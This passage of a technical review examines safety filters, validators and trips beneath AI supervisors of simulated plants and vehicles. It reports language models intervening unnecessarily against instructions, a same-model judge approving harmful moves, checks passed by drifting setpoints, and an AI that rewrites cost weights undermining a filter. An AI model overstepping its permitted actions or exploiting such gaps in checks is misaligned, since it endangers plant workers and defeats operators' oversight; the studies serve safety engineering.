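| Cart with a pole, moving target | bias of 5 | 23% | 68% | 0% |
| Simple cart, holding still | bias of 2 | 81% | solver failed | 0% |

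Of the systems tested in these experiments, the tanks are the most like a process plant. No experiment involved a reactor, a building or a power system. Both filters prevented every violation in the tanks, even under the fixed command, which ignored the tank levels. The predictive filter's task was easy, though, because the simulation used the same linear model as the filter.

The predictive filter nearly tripled the violations in the test with the pole and a moving target. Its model was a linear approximation of a nonlinear system, and at the permitted limit of 29 degrees from upright it overestimates by about 17% how strongly a push on the cart tilts the pole. Model error cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model was good enough for holding still under the same bias. The filter also failed on the simple cart, which has the same equations as the cart in front of the wall and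 which the model describes exactly.

Yin and colleagues blame the short planning horizon, which they think lets small corrections lead the system into states from which it cannot be saved. In the proof, however, a short horizon only makes a filter more cautious, and with an exact model, if a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. Unless the solver wrongly reported a failure, the tested filter must have failed to meet one of the proof's other conditions, such as a truly invariant terminal set. Buyers of a "predictive safety filter" have reason to check that set, because it is easy to leave out and its absence doesn't show while the commands are good.

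The learned filter had no violations in any tested setting. The paper also derives a certificate for such filters, but it covers only linear systems, so the only evidence for the filter on the pole comes from the test runs.

### Three hundred crossings without a collision

A predictive filter can also search for a safe plan by trial and error. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that simulates the proposed command and then tries 757 random command sequences from the resulting state. If at least one sequence avoids a collision, the filter passes the proposed command and stores that sequence as a backup. Otherwise, it carries out the backup it stored earlier.

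The safety filter was tested in simulation at a road junction without traffic lights. A learned controller, trained to cross quickly and avoid collisions, set every vehicle's acceleration. Each row of the table covers 100 cases that were not in the controller's training data.

| Vehicles | Collisions without the filter | Collisions with the filter | Cases in which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
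| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 |

With five vehicles, at least 23 of the 38 interventions came in cases that would have ended without a collision. Random search leads to this kind of error because it can fail to find a safe plan that exists. Any plan it accepts as safe is safe if the model is correct, and in this test the model was exact.

The number 757 comes from a bound on needless interventions:

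$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+1\Big).$$

If the filter draws $N$ sequences and intervenes, then with confidence $1-\beta$ at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of all the sequences it could have drawn were safe. Park and colleagues chose $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=10^{-16}$. The bound depends on how the filter draws its sequences. In a separate test with one robot among obstacles, a filter that drew all its sequences around a single route got stuck, while one that drew them around several routes reached the goal.

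Even with zero collisions in 300 crossings, the true collision rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, if the crossings are independent. Showing that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 crossings without a collision, all with the same controller. The controller tested here was already safe in most cases. If a supervisor rewrote its objective to reward only speed, researchers would need a new set of crossings to estimate the collision rate.

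### A filter with only a statistical guarantee

Some machines have no usable model. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) tested a filter on simulated cars that navigate by camera images. A neural network estimates a safety value for each proposed action, and a positive value means the car should be able to avoid obstacles. The usual filter hands control to a learned safe policy whenever this value falls below a fixed threshold. Their filter compares each estimate with the one made a step later, and raises the threshold if the earlier estimate was too high.

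In the harder of two tests, the car drove to a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles, in 25 runs of 1,000 steps. On average, 287 steps per run were unsafe without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with the strictest adaptive one. But the car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the strictest adaptive one. Both filters gave the safe policy control over 40% of the time. Here too, a step counted as unsafe if the network's value was negative. The test did not count collisions, so an error in the network would affect both the filter and the score.

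The formal guarantee is that, in the long run, the filter overestimates safety on no more than a chosen fraction of steps, such as 20%. Those errors can still come on consecutive steps, and the guarantee does not cover collisions.

This kind of averaging works poorly for an optimizer whose cost function can change. The filter's extra safety margin shrinks as its error allowance grows. With the settings from the team's simpler test, the allowance starts from a target of 20%, rises by one percentage point after each acceptable estimate and falls by four after each bad one. After about 80 acceptable estimates in a row, the allowance exceeds 100% and the extra margin is zero. If a supervisor rewrites the cost function at that point, the filter has no extra margin for the new commands and regains it only by making errors.

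### Model error, and plans that exploit it

Huriot and colleagues also used the simpler test to measure the effect of model error. The car had trained at a constant speed, and they then varied its speed at random between zero and twice that value. Over 16 runs of about 600 steps, unsafe steps per run rose from 1.2 to 3.8 with the fixed threshold and from 0 to 2.0 with the adaptive one. Without a filter, there were about 15 per run whether or not the speed varied. The filters kept most of their benefit despite speed errors of up to 100%, but these errors changed at every step and largely cancelled out. A persistent error, like the weak brakes in the earlier cart example, adds up over the whole plan.

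Roullier and colleagues measured the error of the filter's model on the loader. They started the model from recorded states, fed it the recorded commands followed by a full stop, and compared its predictions with where the loader went. They added the largest gap as an extra margin around every obstacle. Their proof holds as long as the model is never wrong by more than this margin, but the margin reflects only the conditions in the recordings. The model assumes flat ground, for instance. During an earlier drive without the filter, the loader ran slightly faster than commanded on a slope, overshot a turning point and left its path by 1.5 m. An optimizer given a new incentive to go faster could take the loader to speeds and slopes that the recordings don't cover.

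If a predictive filter's model underestimates the danger in some region, the filter's search may well pick a plan that goes there. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* tests a filter whose model consists of five neural networks trained on the same data. To avoid such plans, the filter rejects any that pass through states where the networks' predictions differ too much.

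The researchers compared this filter with an earlier one that lacks the constraint. They trained a reinforcement learning algorithm behind each filter in simulation, with eight random seeds per machine. Ranges in the table run from the lowest result across seeds to the highest.

| Machine | Training steps with no safe plan, earlier filter | Training steps with no safe plan, new filter | Commands corrected in evaluation, earlier filter | Commands corrected in evaluation, new filter |
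|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.56% | 0.04% | 0–50% | 11–52% |
| Cart with a pole | 7.15% | 0.75% | 0–80% | 46–96% |
| Drone | 0.65% | 0.42% | 0–39% | 81–100% |

The new filter also had fewer violations during training, especially on the cart and the drone, and the learners performed about as well with it. The researchers think the earlier filter did worse because nothing stopped it from exploiting its model. That is plausible, but the filters also use different solvers and uncertainty estimates, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

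All five networks could be wrong in the same way, so their agreement does not prove accuracy either. Schoellig and colleagues similarly warn that Bayesian linear regression, another way to learn a model, gives uncertainty bounds that are too narrow if the model has the wrong form.

The tested version also simplifies the method in ways that break its formal guarantee. If it fails to find a new plan before the last stored one runs out, it passes the learner's command unchecked. This may be acceptable in a simulation, but on a reactor whose cost function an AI has rewritten, the filter would be off when it was most needed, leaving only the trip to stop the process.

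### Learners that train behind a filter

Suppose a learner controls the cart in front of the wall and gets a reward for being close to it. Once the cart is close, the filter changes every proposed +1 to 0. The learner gets the same reward whether it proposes +1 or 0, so the reward doesn't train it to choose 0 over +1. If someone later removes the filter, the next +1 sends the cart into the wall.

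This indifference does not hurt performance while the filter is on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner that ignores the filter entirely can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), which studies ways to train with a predictive filter, reports that filtering can also speed up training because the learner explores only safe states. Some methods subtract a penalty from the reward for each correction, either a fixed amount or one proportional to the correction's size. Either penalty would teach the cart's learner to propose 0. But the penalty is another weight in a cost function, and an AI that can change that weight can set it to zero before the next round of training.

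A learner can also adapt to one particular filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots playing a competitive game learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. The researchers consider it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. If engineers later tightened the filter's limits, the robot would face corrections it had never encountered in training.

The drone's learner seems to have relied heavily on the filter, which changed at least 81% of its commands in evaluation. The researchers note that many of these changes may have been tiny. They also kept the filter on, so the test does not show what the drone would have done without it. The racing car's network, by contrast, came to need few corrections. It had better guidance in training, because the racing controller supplied the right command for every state the car visited.

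A supervisor that tunes an MPC by watching production faces the same problem as the cart's learner, even though the MPC itself does not learn. With a filter holding the reactor at 99 bar, cutting the penalty $\rho$ from 50 to 2 raises output and causes no trip. The supervisor cannot tell that the new value is dangerous unless it also sees how often and by how much the filter intervenes.

### Computing time

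If a filter finishes late, the machine keeps following the previous command. The racing car's filter ran on a laptop and had 12.5 milliseconds per step. On the loader, the interval between commands averaged 0.28 seconds, close to the planned 0.25, but once reached 0.59 seconds while the machine was moving slowly towards its final stop. At 2 m/s, the extra 0.34 seconds would have let the loader travel almost 0.7 m further before the next correction.

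The filter with five neural networks needed 0.04 to 0.1 seconds per step for the pendulum, 0.3 to 1.7 seconds for the cart with a pole, and 10 to 26 seconds for the drone, which is far too slow for a real drone. Learning the filter in advance avoids most of this computation. For the water tanks, Yin and colleagues report about 21,500 arithmetic operations per step for their learned filter and 2.6 million for the predictive filter.

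Process plants tolerate computing delays better because they change slowly. If the reactor's filter ran once a minute and took 26 seconds to find a plan, a pressure increasing at 1 bar per minute would rise by about 0.4 bar during the search. Engineers could allow for that by lowering the filter's boundary by the same amount.

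## Simulated plants with a language model above the protection layer

The filter tests mostly used vehicles, robots or small laboratory systems. Three studies from 2026 come closer to a process plant. In each, a language model supervises the ordinary controllers of a simulated chemical process, and software checks the model's proposals before they take effect.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant in which a reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column purifies the acetone. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks that simulate safety instrumented functions. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, by Khalid Alhazmi of the chemical company SABIC, uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test plant since 1993. Its recycle streams connect the reactor to the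 vessels downstream, so the effects of a change can take hours to appear. Rosenthal's study, described earlier, uses a simulated distillation column with a gate that simulates each proposal 30 minutes ahead. It is a preprint by one independent author, and its main results come from one column and one language model.

### What the models could change

In OperAItor, the language model could change the setpoints of the eight loops within fixed ranges, set the feed rate, start standby pumps and request a few auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling. It could not retune a controller, change a trip limit or bypass an interlock. Alhazmi's models could change nine setpoints, switch on two groups of prepared control loops, run four prepared procedures or shut the plant down. Rosenthal's model could change only two purity setpoints.

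OperAItor's interlocks, including their limits, are largely outside the state that the AI can change, and they make no predictions. They read the simulated plant's true state, so a biased pressure sensor affects the control loop but not the interlock. Interlocks in a real plant would lack this protection because they rely on transmitters, which can be wrong. The valves are the weak point because the high-pressure interlock opens the same hydrogen vent that the pressure loop uses, as well as a separate blowdown valve. In scenarios where the vent loses most of its capacity, both the control loop and the interlock lose that capacity.

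Rosenthal's column has no trips beneath the gate, so the gate is its only protection.

### Plant stops under five kinds of check

Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as a failed pump, a loss of condenser cooling or a leaking drum. Without a language model, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop, and the total loss compared with fault-free operation was $399,000. Most of that is an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop. In scenarios where the plant would trip without the model, each fault lasts until at least ten minutes after the time of that trip, so the model has to keep the plant running until the fault disappears.

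Every proposal first had to pass a basic check that the command existed and was within its permitted range. The researchers then compared five configurations:

- **No validator.** The plant carries out the first proposal that passes the basic check.
- **Judge.** A second call to the same language model approves or rejects the proposal.
- **Simulation.** A copy of the plant runs 30 minutes ahead under the proposal. If no proposal fully restores normal operation, the validator may choose the best one, provided it improves on doing nothing.
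- **Rules.** The model must submit a record that cites evidence from a trusted log, names the hazard and lists the required procedure steps. A diagnosis written by a language model does not count as evidence.
- **Rules and simulation.** A proposal must pass the rules and then a 30-minute simulation.

The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios, with the remaining loss in brackets, in thousands of dollars. GPT-5 nano appears twice because the researchers first let it make a new decision every five minutes while a fault persisted, and later only when certain events occurred.

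| Model | No validator | Judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 (220) | 11 (264) | 5 (139) | 5 (140) | 6 (162) |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 (166) | 6 (154) | 7 (167) | 5 (134) | 7 (162) |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 (164) | 7 (164) | 7 (165) | 8 (190) | 7 (161) |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 (164) | 7 (164) | 7 (165) | 7 (164) | 7 (161) |
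| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 (290) | 15 (329) | 12 (268) | 7 (164) | 9 (202) |

The number seven recurs because almost every configuration failed the same seven scenarios. Three involved a leaking drum. The other four involved a loss of condenser cooling, and for these an offline search found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits. For the three larger models, a validator therefore had little left to prevent in the event-driven runs.

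Validation made more difference when GPT-5 nano could intervene repeatedly. In the drum-leak scenario, the model without validation lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained the drum faster. The plant tripped at 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when nobody intervened. With the simulation check, the plant ran at lower throughput with less demand for liquid from the drum, and it kept running until the leak ended.

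The improvement for Llama 3.2 3B, from 13 stops to seven, may have little to do with blocking bad actions. Without a validator, the model issued no command in any of the four scenarios with a single failed pump. With the rules, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The researchers suggest that the required record and the feedback on rejected proposals guided the model towards a usable command, but they cannot separate this effect from that of the rules themselves.

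All four are small models, and the researchers ran each combination only once. A difference of one or two stops is therefore weak evidence that one validator is better than another.

### A language model as the judge

Written criteria required the judge to check whether the proposal addressed the suspected fault, moved the process in the right direction, stayed away from protective limits and was proportionate. The judge received the plant's measurements, the diagnosis and the relevant plant knowledge, but did not simulate anything. If it rejected all four permitted attempts, the plant received no new command.

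Such a judge can fail by approving a harmful action or by blocking a useful one. Both happened with GPT-5 nano under repeated decisions, where stops rose from nine to 11. When the hydrogen vent lost capacity, for example, the judge approved repeated throughput cuts and pressure-setpoint changes. The plant survived the fault but tripped at 246 minutes on a low drum level elsewhere in the process. Without validation, the plant had tripped the same way at 237 minutes.

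With Llama 3.2 3B, there were 15 stops with the judge and 13 without. Chance could explain a difference this small. Even if outcomes differed in only two scenarios, and the judge did worse in both, chance alone would make both differences go the same way half the time. Across all five comparisons, the judge did worse twice, better once and the same twice. These results give little reason to count a judge as a protection layer, though they do not show that judges generally make a plant worse.

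The likely reason is that the two calls make the same mistakes. In a supplementary test on six scenarios that GPT-5 nano had failed, the researchers gave the models more information about the control loops and the process. In several trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini still proposed more reflux, which draws liquid from the drum, while the drum was emptying. A judge that uses the same model and information could easily approve that proposal, which would be a common-cause failure of the proposal and the check. A judge from another model family might share fewer errors, but the study did not test one.

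### Five approved moves and a trip

Alhazmi tested four configurations of three models: Claude Sonnet-5 at high and low reasoning effort, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each ran 13 scenarios with three different patterns of measurement noise, or 156 episodes in all, each lasting up to 48 simulated hours. Three episodes ended in a trip. The clearest case began with a disturbance that the ordinary control loops could handle without help:

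1. Two hours into the episode, the composition of one feed stream began to vary at random. Reactor pressure stayed close to its normal value.
2. GLM-5.2 diagnosed several simultaneous faults. Between 4.0 and 9.6 hours, it switched on the override loops, cut production by 25%, switched on the composition loops and changed reactor and pressure setpoints, making five moves in total.
3. Before each move, the validator copied the plant's state and simulated six hours with the move and six hours without it. All five moves passed.
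4. Together, the moves set off a large oscillation in the flows between the vessels. The level in the stripper, the last vessel in the process, began to swing.
5. At 16.5 hours, the stripper reached its low-level limit and the plant tripped.

The check on the last move covered the period up to 15.6 hours, almost an hour before the trip. Alhazmi attributes the failure to checking each action in isolation over six hours. Each simulation started from the plant's current state, so it included the effects of earlier moves, but it left out later moves and anything that happened more than six hours ahead.

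The proof for predictive safety filters avoids this problem by requiring every plan to end in a state from which the plant can stay safe, but the six-hour check has no such requirement. In the earlier cart example, a check that covered only two seconds would have approved the acceleration of +1, because the cart doesn't pass the wall until the third second.

Two other features made the check easier to pass. It required each move to preserve a margin to the pressure and temperature limits, unless doing nothing was about as bad, but it required no margin for vessel levels, so a move could leave the stripper almost empty and still pass. The test for trips also compared each move with doing nothing. If the first four moves had already made a trip unavoidable, the fifth could still have passed, even with a longer simulation, as long as it brought the trip forward by no more than six minutes.

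A validator of this kind also cannot rescue the plant, because it can only reject proposals, not start a recovery of its own. From 10.5 hours onwards, a six-hour forecast with no further moves should have predicted the trip, but GLM-5.2 made no further accepted moves.

The other two trips also involved the stripper. In one, Sonnet-5 at low effort mistook a change in feed composition for a sticking valve. It changed vessel-level setpoints four times before switching on the composition loops, and the plant tripped seven hours after that. At high effort, the same model diagnosed the problem correctly and kept the plant running, but a single pair of runs is little evidence about reasoning effort in general. In the other, GLM-5.2 first found the right cause, then changed its diagnosis half an hour later to a feed loss that had not happened. The setpoint changes that followed led to a trip at 22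 hours.

Alhazmi's account of the validator's role appears to contradict itself. Alhazmi writes in one passage that all three trips occurred with no validator rejections, and in another that the simulation check vetoed two proposals in the Sonnet-5 episode that tripped. Both can be true if the first passage refers only to the actions the plant carried out, all of which had passed the validator. If it refers to all proposals, the passages conflict, and the claim of no rejections can be relied on only for the two GLM-5.2 episodes. If the two vetoes did occur, the check detected danger in the Sonnet-5 episode and blocked two steps, but the steps it approved still led to a trip.

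### Action where none was needed

Five of the 13 scenarios needed no intervention, because basic control kept the plant within its limits for the full 48 hours. The models intervened anyway in 40 of the 60 episodes based on these scenarios. Sonnet-5 did so in nine of 15 episodes at high effort and seven of 15 at low effort, and the other two models each did so in 12 of 15. The models had instructions to leave disturbances alone if the plant would correct them itself, and each decision came with an accurate six-hour forecast of what would happen without intervention.

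Only one of the 40 unneeded interventions, the GLM-5.2 case above, ended in a trip. One trip in 60 episodes of up to 48 hours is still about three a year, which would put a safety function in high-demand mode. But a rate based on one event is very uncertain, and a real plant would not face such disturbances continuously.

The plant placed fewer demands on the trips with the language models than with a reduced control system alone, but more than with full conventional control. With some of its advanced control loops switched off, the plant tripped in 15 of 39 episodes. With the language models supervising this reduced system, it tripped in three of 156. Much of this improvement came from the models switching on loops that engineers had already designed. With all the conventional loops on and no language model, the plant never tripped. It also made more product, averaging 1,123 cubic metres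 per episode, compared with 999 to 1,058 under the language models.

Alhazmi proposes a gate that blocks any move as long as the plant is forecast to stay within limits if nothing is done. In a small pilot on four scenarios, a conservative gate reduced the share of time that DeepSeek-V4-Flash managed the plant without handing over to an operator from 100% to 41%. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for a plant with good conventional control.

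### A product specification on a safety limit

Rosenthal's gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590 of them. It blocked 534 of those because the column's target for the purity of its top product was 99%, which was also the gate's upper safety limit. This is like giving the reactor a pressure setpoint of 100 bar, the pressure at which its trip acts.

After some feed changes, the linear MPC settled with the purity 0.004 to 0.06 percentage points above the target, but the gate tolerated only 0.0001 points. The gate's simulated copy of the column therefore broke the limit at the start or soon afterwards, even if the language model had proposed the correct target.

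In three of the five scenarios at the column's normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of 12 proposals in every run. The first proposal, the specification, stayed in force, and the language model had no further effect. At another operating point, with less feed, all 50 runs ended at the first proposal because the gate rejected the specification and there was no earlier accepted target to fall back on. Without the gate, the model had controlled the column well at this operating point.

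Rosenthal suggests fixing this by moving the specification inside the limit by more than the MPC's usual settling error. Whoever sets such a limit also has to know how the controller beneath it behaves. An AI that can write the specification could move it back to the limit and recreate the problem, and the gate would then block good proposals as well as bad ones.

Rosenthal also sorts the same 590 blocks by their effect:

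| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a proposal that departed from the specification | 318 |
| Replaced the specification with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run because there was no accepted target | 51 |

Rosenthal calls the 318 proposals in the first row actively harmful. At least 263 of them are also among the 534 blocks caused by the purity limit. The gate improved control in some scenarios. After a 20% drop in feed at the normal operating point, the median accumulated purity error was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it. But the gate also rejected the correct target in the same conditions, and it improved control mainly because its fallback happened to be a good setpoint. The 318 blocks are therefore weak evidence that the gate can tell harmful proposals from harmless ones.

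The gate's effect on a different failure is better evidence. After a 20% rise in feed at two operating points, the model sometimes kept moving its setpoint to match the drifting product purity. This happened in six of ten ungated runs at one point and five of ten at the other. At the first point, the gate reduced the median accumulated error from 6.4 to 0.49, and the 95th percentile from 11.5 to 0.77.

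The gate limited the drift but did not reverse it. The early proposals all passed because each was safe for the next 30 minutes. When the gate later began blocking proposals, it fell back to the last accepted target, which had already drifted. No run Rosenthal examined returned to within 0.001 of the specification in the hour simulated. Adding one instruction to the prompt removed the drift in all 20 ungated runs at these two points. The instruction worked on this model, but the gate's limits apply whether or not the model follows it.

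Rosenthal reports that the gate detected 100% of violations, but notes that this is true by construction. The gate's own simulation defined what counted as a violation, so the 100% figure leaves out the early drift, which was the gate's most important miss.

### Checks that start from the exact state of the plant

The simulation checks in all three studies had advantages that a real plant would not provide.

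| | Vyas and Mercangöz | Alhazmi | Rosenthal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the check looks ahead | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 30 minutes |
| Model used by the check | same as the plant | same as the plant | same as the plant |
| Starting state | exact | exact | exact |
| Disturbances in the check | current faults continue | current disturbance included | feed held at its current value |
| Protection beneath the check | 11 interlocks | trips on pressure, temperature and vessel levels | none |

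On a real plant, software has to estimate the state from noisy sensors, and its model of the plant is always somewhat wrong. Alhazmi deliberately uses perfect prediction as an upper bound. Model errors therefore cannot explain the three trips or the 40 unneeded interventions, which makes these failures more informative. But perfect prediction also makes the successes weaker evidence of how the system would perform on a real plant.

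Alhazmi's language models could also query the simulator before making a proposal, and the validator then used the same simulator to check it. A model that has already tried a move in the simulator will rarely propose one that fails the check. This may be why the simulation check rejected none of the proposals in 468 decisions by Sonnet-5 at high effort. When Alhazmi removed the simulation check, and then the whole validator, this model at the same effort setting still kept the plant running in all 39 episodes.

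The second check is redundant if the simulator is exact, and repeats the planner's error if it is wrong. If the reactor's simulator underestimated the effect of feed on pressure, the AI would choose a feed rate that looked safe, the validator would approve it, and only the trip would respond to the actual pressure. The manufacturing system of Li and colleagues has a similar weakness. A validator would be more useful if it had a separately built model or compared earlier predictions with the plant's actual behavior. Alhazmi recommends the comparison, with control passing to a fixed safe procedure or a human operator when predictions and measurements diverge.

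A longer horizon would catch some slow failures, including the drift in Rosenthal's column. But prediction errors usually grow with time, so an imperfect simulator may be least accurate in the later hours, when those failures would appear. The 30-minute check in OperAItor partly compensates by scheduling another decision after ten minutes when it has found only a partial remedy.

Vyas and Mercangöz also gave the language model extra time by pausing the simulated plant while the model and validator worked. Mistral 7B with the simulation check needed an average of 405 seconds per decision. If nobody intervenes, a failed reflux pump stops the plant in 414 seconds (6.9 minutes), so on a running plant the decision could easily have come too late. Alhazmi let the plant run for three minutes before each accepted action took effect, which is more realistic, but this delay did not depend on how long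 the model took.

### Trips that count as failures

In OperAItor and Alhazmi's study, a run counts as a failure if an interlock stops the plant. This makes sense for production, since a stop costs money and restarting carries its own risk. But the same event also shows that the protection worked, because the interlock acted when the AI or the fault drove the process to its limit.

The plant-stop counts for OperAItor also include runs that ended because equipment was damaged, the plant model left its valid range, or the numerical solver failed. Damage would suggest that protection had failed, but a solver failure is not evidence about protection. The researchers recorded these causes separately but combined them in their main results, so the difference between 15 stops and 13 cannot show whether the judge made the plant more dangerous.

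Unlike the reactor's trip, the trips in these simulations also do not fail at random. The studies mainly measure how often a language model causes or prevents demands on the protection. Figures on how often a trip fails on demand have to come from real equipment.

Counting only trips can also favour a poor supervisor. Alhazmi compared conventional control with a supervisor that followed fixed alarm rules, in 64 further scenarios without language models. The rule-based supervisor avoided a trip in 191 of 192 episodes and conventional control in 189. But the rule-based supervisor broke operating constraints about 11 times as often and intervened in 78 of the 135 episodes that needed no action.

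### Powers that none of the models had

None of the three studies let the AI rewrite an optimizer's cost weights, constraint limits or a trip point. Neither OperAItor nor Alhazmi's plant had an MPC, and Rosenthal's model could change only the MPC's targets. The results therefore concern an AI with a short list of permitted actions. They do not show what would happen if the AI could cut the reactor's penalty $\rho$ or raise its limit $p_{\max}$.

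Researchers have given language models such powers in other fields. The nearest case is the tracked robot of Gan and colleagues, described earlier. Du and Chan describe LanguageMPC, a driving system in which a language model's high-level decisions adjust the parameters of an MPC. In *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026), a language model sets the weights of an optimizer that divides transmission power among radio channels. A fixed calculation then keeps every allocation within the total power limit, whatever the weights. However, the paper lists the total power, along with the weights, among the values to keep if the language model fails. Whether the guarantee covers a supervisor's mistakes depends on who can change that total, as with $p_{\max}$ in the reactor.

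None of these systems is a process plant with an independent trip. Du and Chan conclude more generally that researchers have hardly analysed how robust a control system is when a language model changes its targets and constraints.

The three plant studies also did not test an AI that was trying to defeat the protection. The closest test was in OperAItor, where a scripted agent made forbidden proposals in 20 offline cases. The rules blocked 12 of them, including four attempts to bypass a protective function. A script does not learn from a rejection or look for a sequence of permitted moves with the same effect. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did use adaptive attackers, but these were outsiders sending messages to language models that operated a simulated nuclear plant. Between 8.7% and 12.1% of attack sessions ended with the loss of a safety function.

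Vyas and Mercangöz have released their simulator, so other researchers could extend it to fill part of this gap. They could replace the eight control loops with an MPC, let the AI write the MPC's weights and limits, and record each demand on an interlock separately from any damage. They could then reward the AI for throughput and see whether it learns to run the plant just below its trip points. To test the separation, they would also need to give the AI the access that an operator's account has on a real plant, including the ability to request bypasses and resets.

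## Records from operating plants

Evidence on how often real trips fail comes mostly from proof tests, in which technicians activate safety equipment and record whether it works. Havtil (2026), Norway's offshore safety regulator, reports the 2025 test results of all production operators on the country's continental shelf and compares them with the failure rate the industry accepts for each type of equipment.

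### Valves that fail their tests

| Equipment | Tests failed in 2025 | Long-term average | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves, closing | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Blowdown valves | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Downhole safety valves | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Pressure relief valves | 2.5% | 2.3% | 4% |

A riser shutdown valve closes the pipe that brings oil or gas up from the seabed. A blowdown valve vents gas to lower the pressure, and a downhole safety valve closes a well below the surface. The detectors easily meet their norms, but the riser and blowdown valves do not. Relief valves, which software cannot alter, fail the largest share of tests in the table.

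Engineers have to halve these figures before comparing them with a design target. Each test comes at the end of an interval, when a hidden failure is most likely to be present, so PFDavg is about half the share of failed tests. For the relief valves it is 1.25%, close to the 1% assumed in the reactor's LOPA. For the riser valves it is 0.65%, which exceeds the 0.5% allowed in the LOPA for the whole trip, including the transmitter and logic unit.

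Converting the same figures into a failure rate also requires the test interval, which is not explicit in the Norwegian barrier data. A failure share of 1.3% means $1.5\times10^{-6}$ failures per hour if the valves were tested yearly and $3.0\times10^{-6}$ if they were tested every six months. Both intervals give the same PFDavg. But if an AI makes demands on the valve frequent, assuming six months instead of a year doubles the valve's calculated contribution to the accident rate.

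The percentages are averages that give each facility equal weight. In 2025, six of 70 facilities exceeded the norm for failures in riser valve closure tests, but the average facility ran only 12 of these tests, so a single failure would give it a failure rate of 8%. One year's results therefore cannot show whether a facility is badly maintained or was unlucky. Over the longer period, 30 facilities exceeded the norm.

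Late maintenance can make a trip less reliable than it was designed to be. Havtil found that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025. The safety-critical backlog fell somewhat, but several facilities still missed their own schedules for that work. If technicians tested the reactor's trip after 18 months instead of 12, its PFDavg would rise from 0.0088 to 0.013, outside the SIL 2 band.

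### Failures that disappear on a second try

Shutdown valves that fail a test often pass the next one without being repaired, according to Cameron, Lewis and colleagues (2023) in *In-service performance of emergency shutdown valves and dependent operational relationships*. In a real demand, the valve must close on the first attempt. If a technician exercises a valve shortly before its official test, the test records its second closure.

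Cameron and colleagues studied whether valves close more slowly after standing open for a long time, and whether several closures in a row free them up. They used control-system logs from four North Sea platforms with an average age of 33 years. Closure time was at most weakly related to the time since the last movement. In six valves with closures less than 24 hours apart, frequent movement had no consistent effect. Judging by this small sample, frequent trips by an AI cannot be counted on to keep a plant's shutoff valve in better condition. The platforms' owners did not supply the target closure times, so the researchers could not count how many closures were too slow.

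Most of a plant's logged data may be unusable. Of 479 valve datasets, only 33 passed the researchers' checks, which required at least seven movements and believable closure times.

British law requires failures of riser shutdown valves to be reported to the regulator, whether they are found in a test or during a real demand. Goff (2016), in *Learning from the Causes of Failures of Offshore Riser Emergency Shutdown Valves*, counted about 180 failures in seven years, or about 26 a year. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of valves in service.

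### Sensors and logic units

The Norwegian research institute SINTEF compiles a handbook of failure rates that engineers use in design calculations. The current edition, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), draws on data from 54 facilities and more than three billion hours of equipment operation. Equipment experts and plant staff read and classified about 30,000 maintenance records by hand. The table gives failures per million hours.

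| Transmitter | Dangerous, found only by a test or demand | Dangerous, found by self-diagnosis | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Level | 1.9 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Flow | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The failures in the middle column are harmless only if the logic unit or an operator responds to the transmitter's fault signal. Marszal found systems where the logic unit ignored that signal. In those systems, a pressure transmitter's effective failure rate is 1.36 per million hours, almost three times the figure the designers would have used.

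The failure rate for level transmitters is about twice the rate in the 2013 edition. Ottermo and colleagues attribute the increase to more data and to the difficulty of measuring level. The new rate is based on 57 failures among 542 transmitters. Rates at individual facilities ranged from 1.1 to 7.2 per million hours, although the highest comes from only two failures. The count excludes ten common-cause or repeating failures at two facilities, which would raise the rate by 18% if included.

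One cause they describe is that some level transmitters infer the level from the weight of the liquid and an assumed average density, so the reading is wrong when the density varies. An AI optimizer that changes a vessel's temperature or composition can therefore make a level trip fail without having any access to it. For this kind of transmitter, the earlier assumption that an AI cannot change the trip's failure rate is doubtful.

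Field evidence is weakest for the logic unit, the part people most often have in mind when they ask whether an AI could reach the trip. Ottermo and colleagues had little operating data for it, so they relied heavily on expert judgement and manufacturers' figures.

### Which valve failures to count

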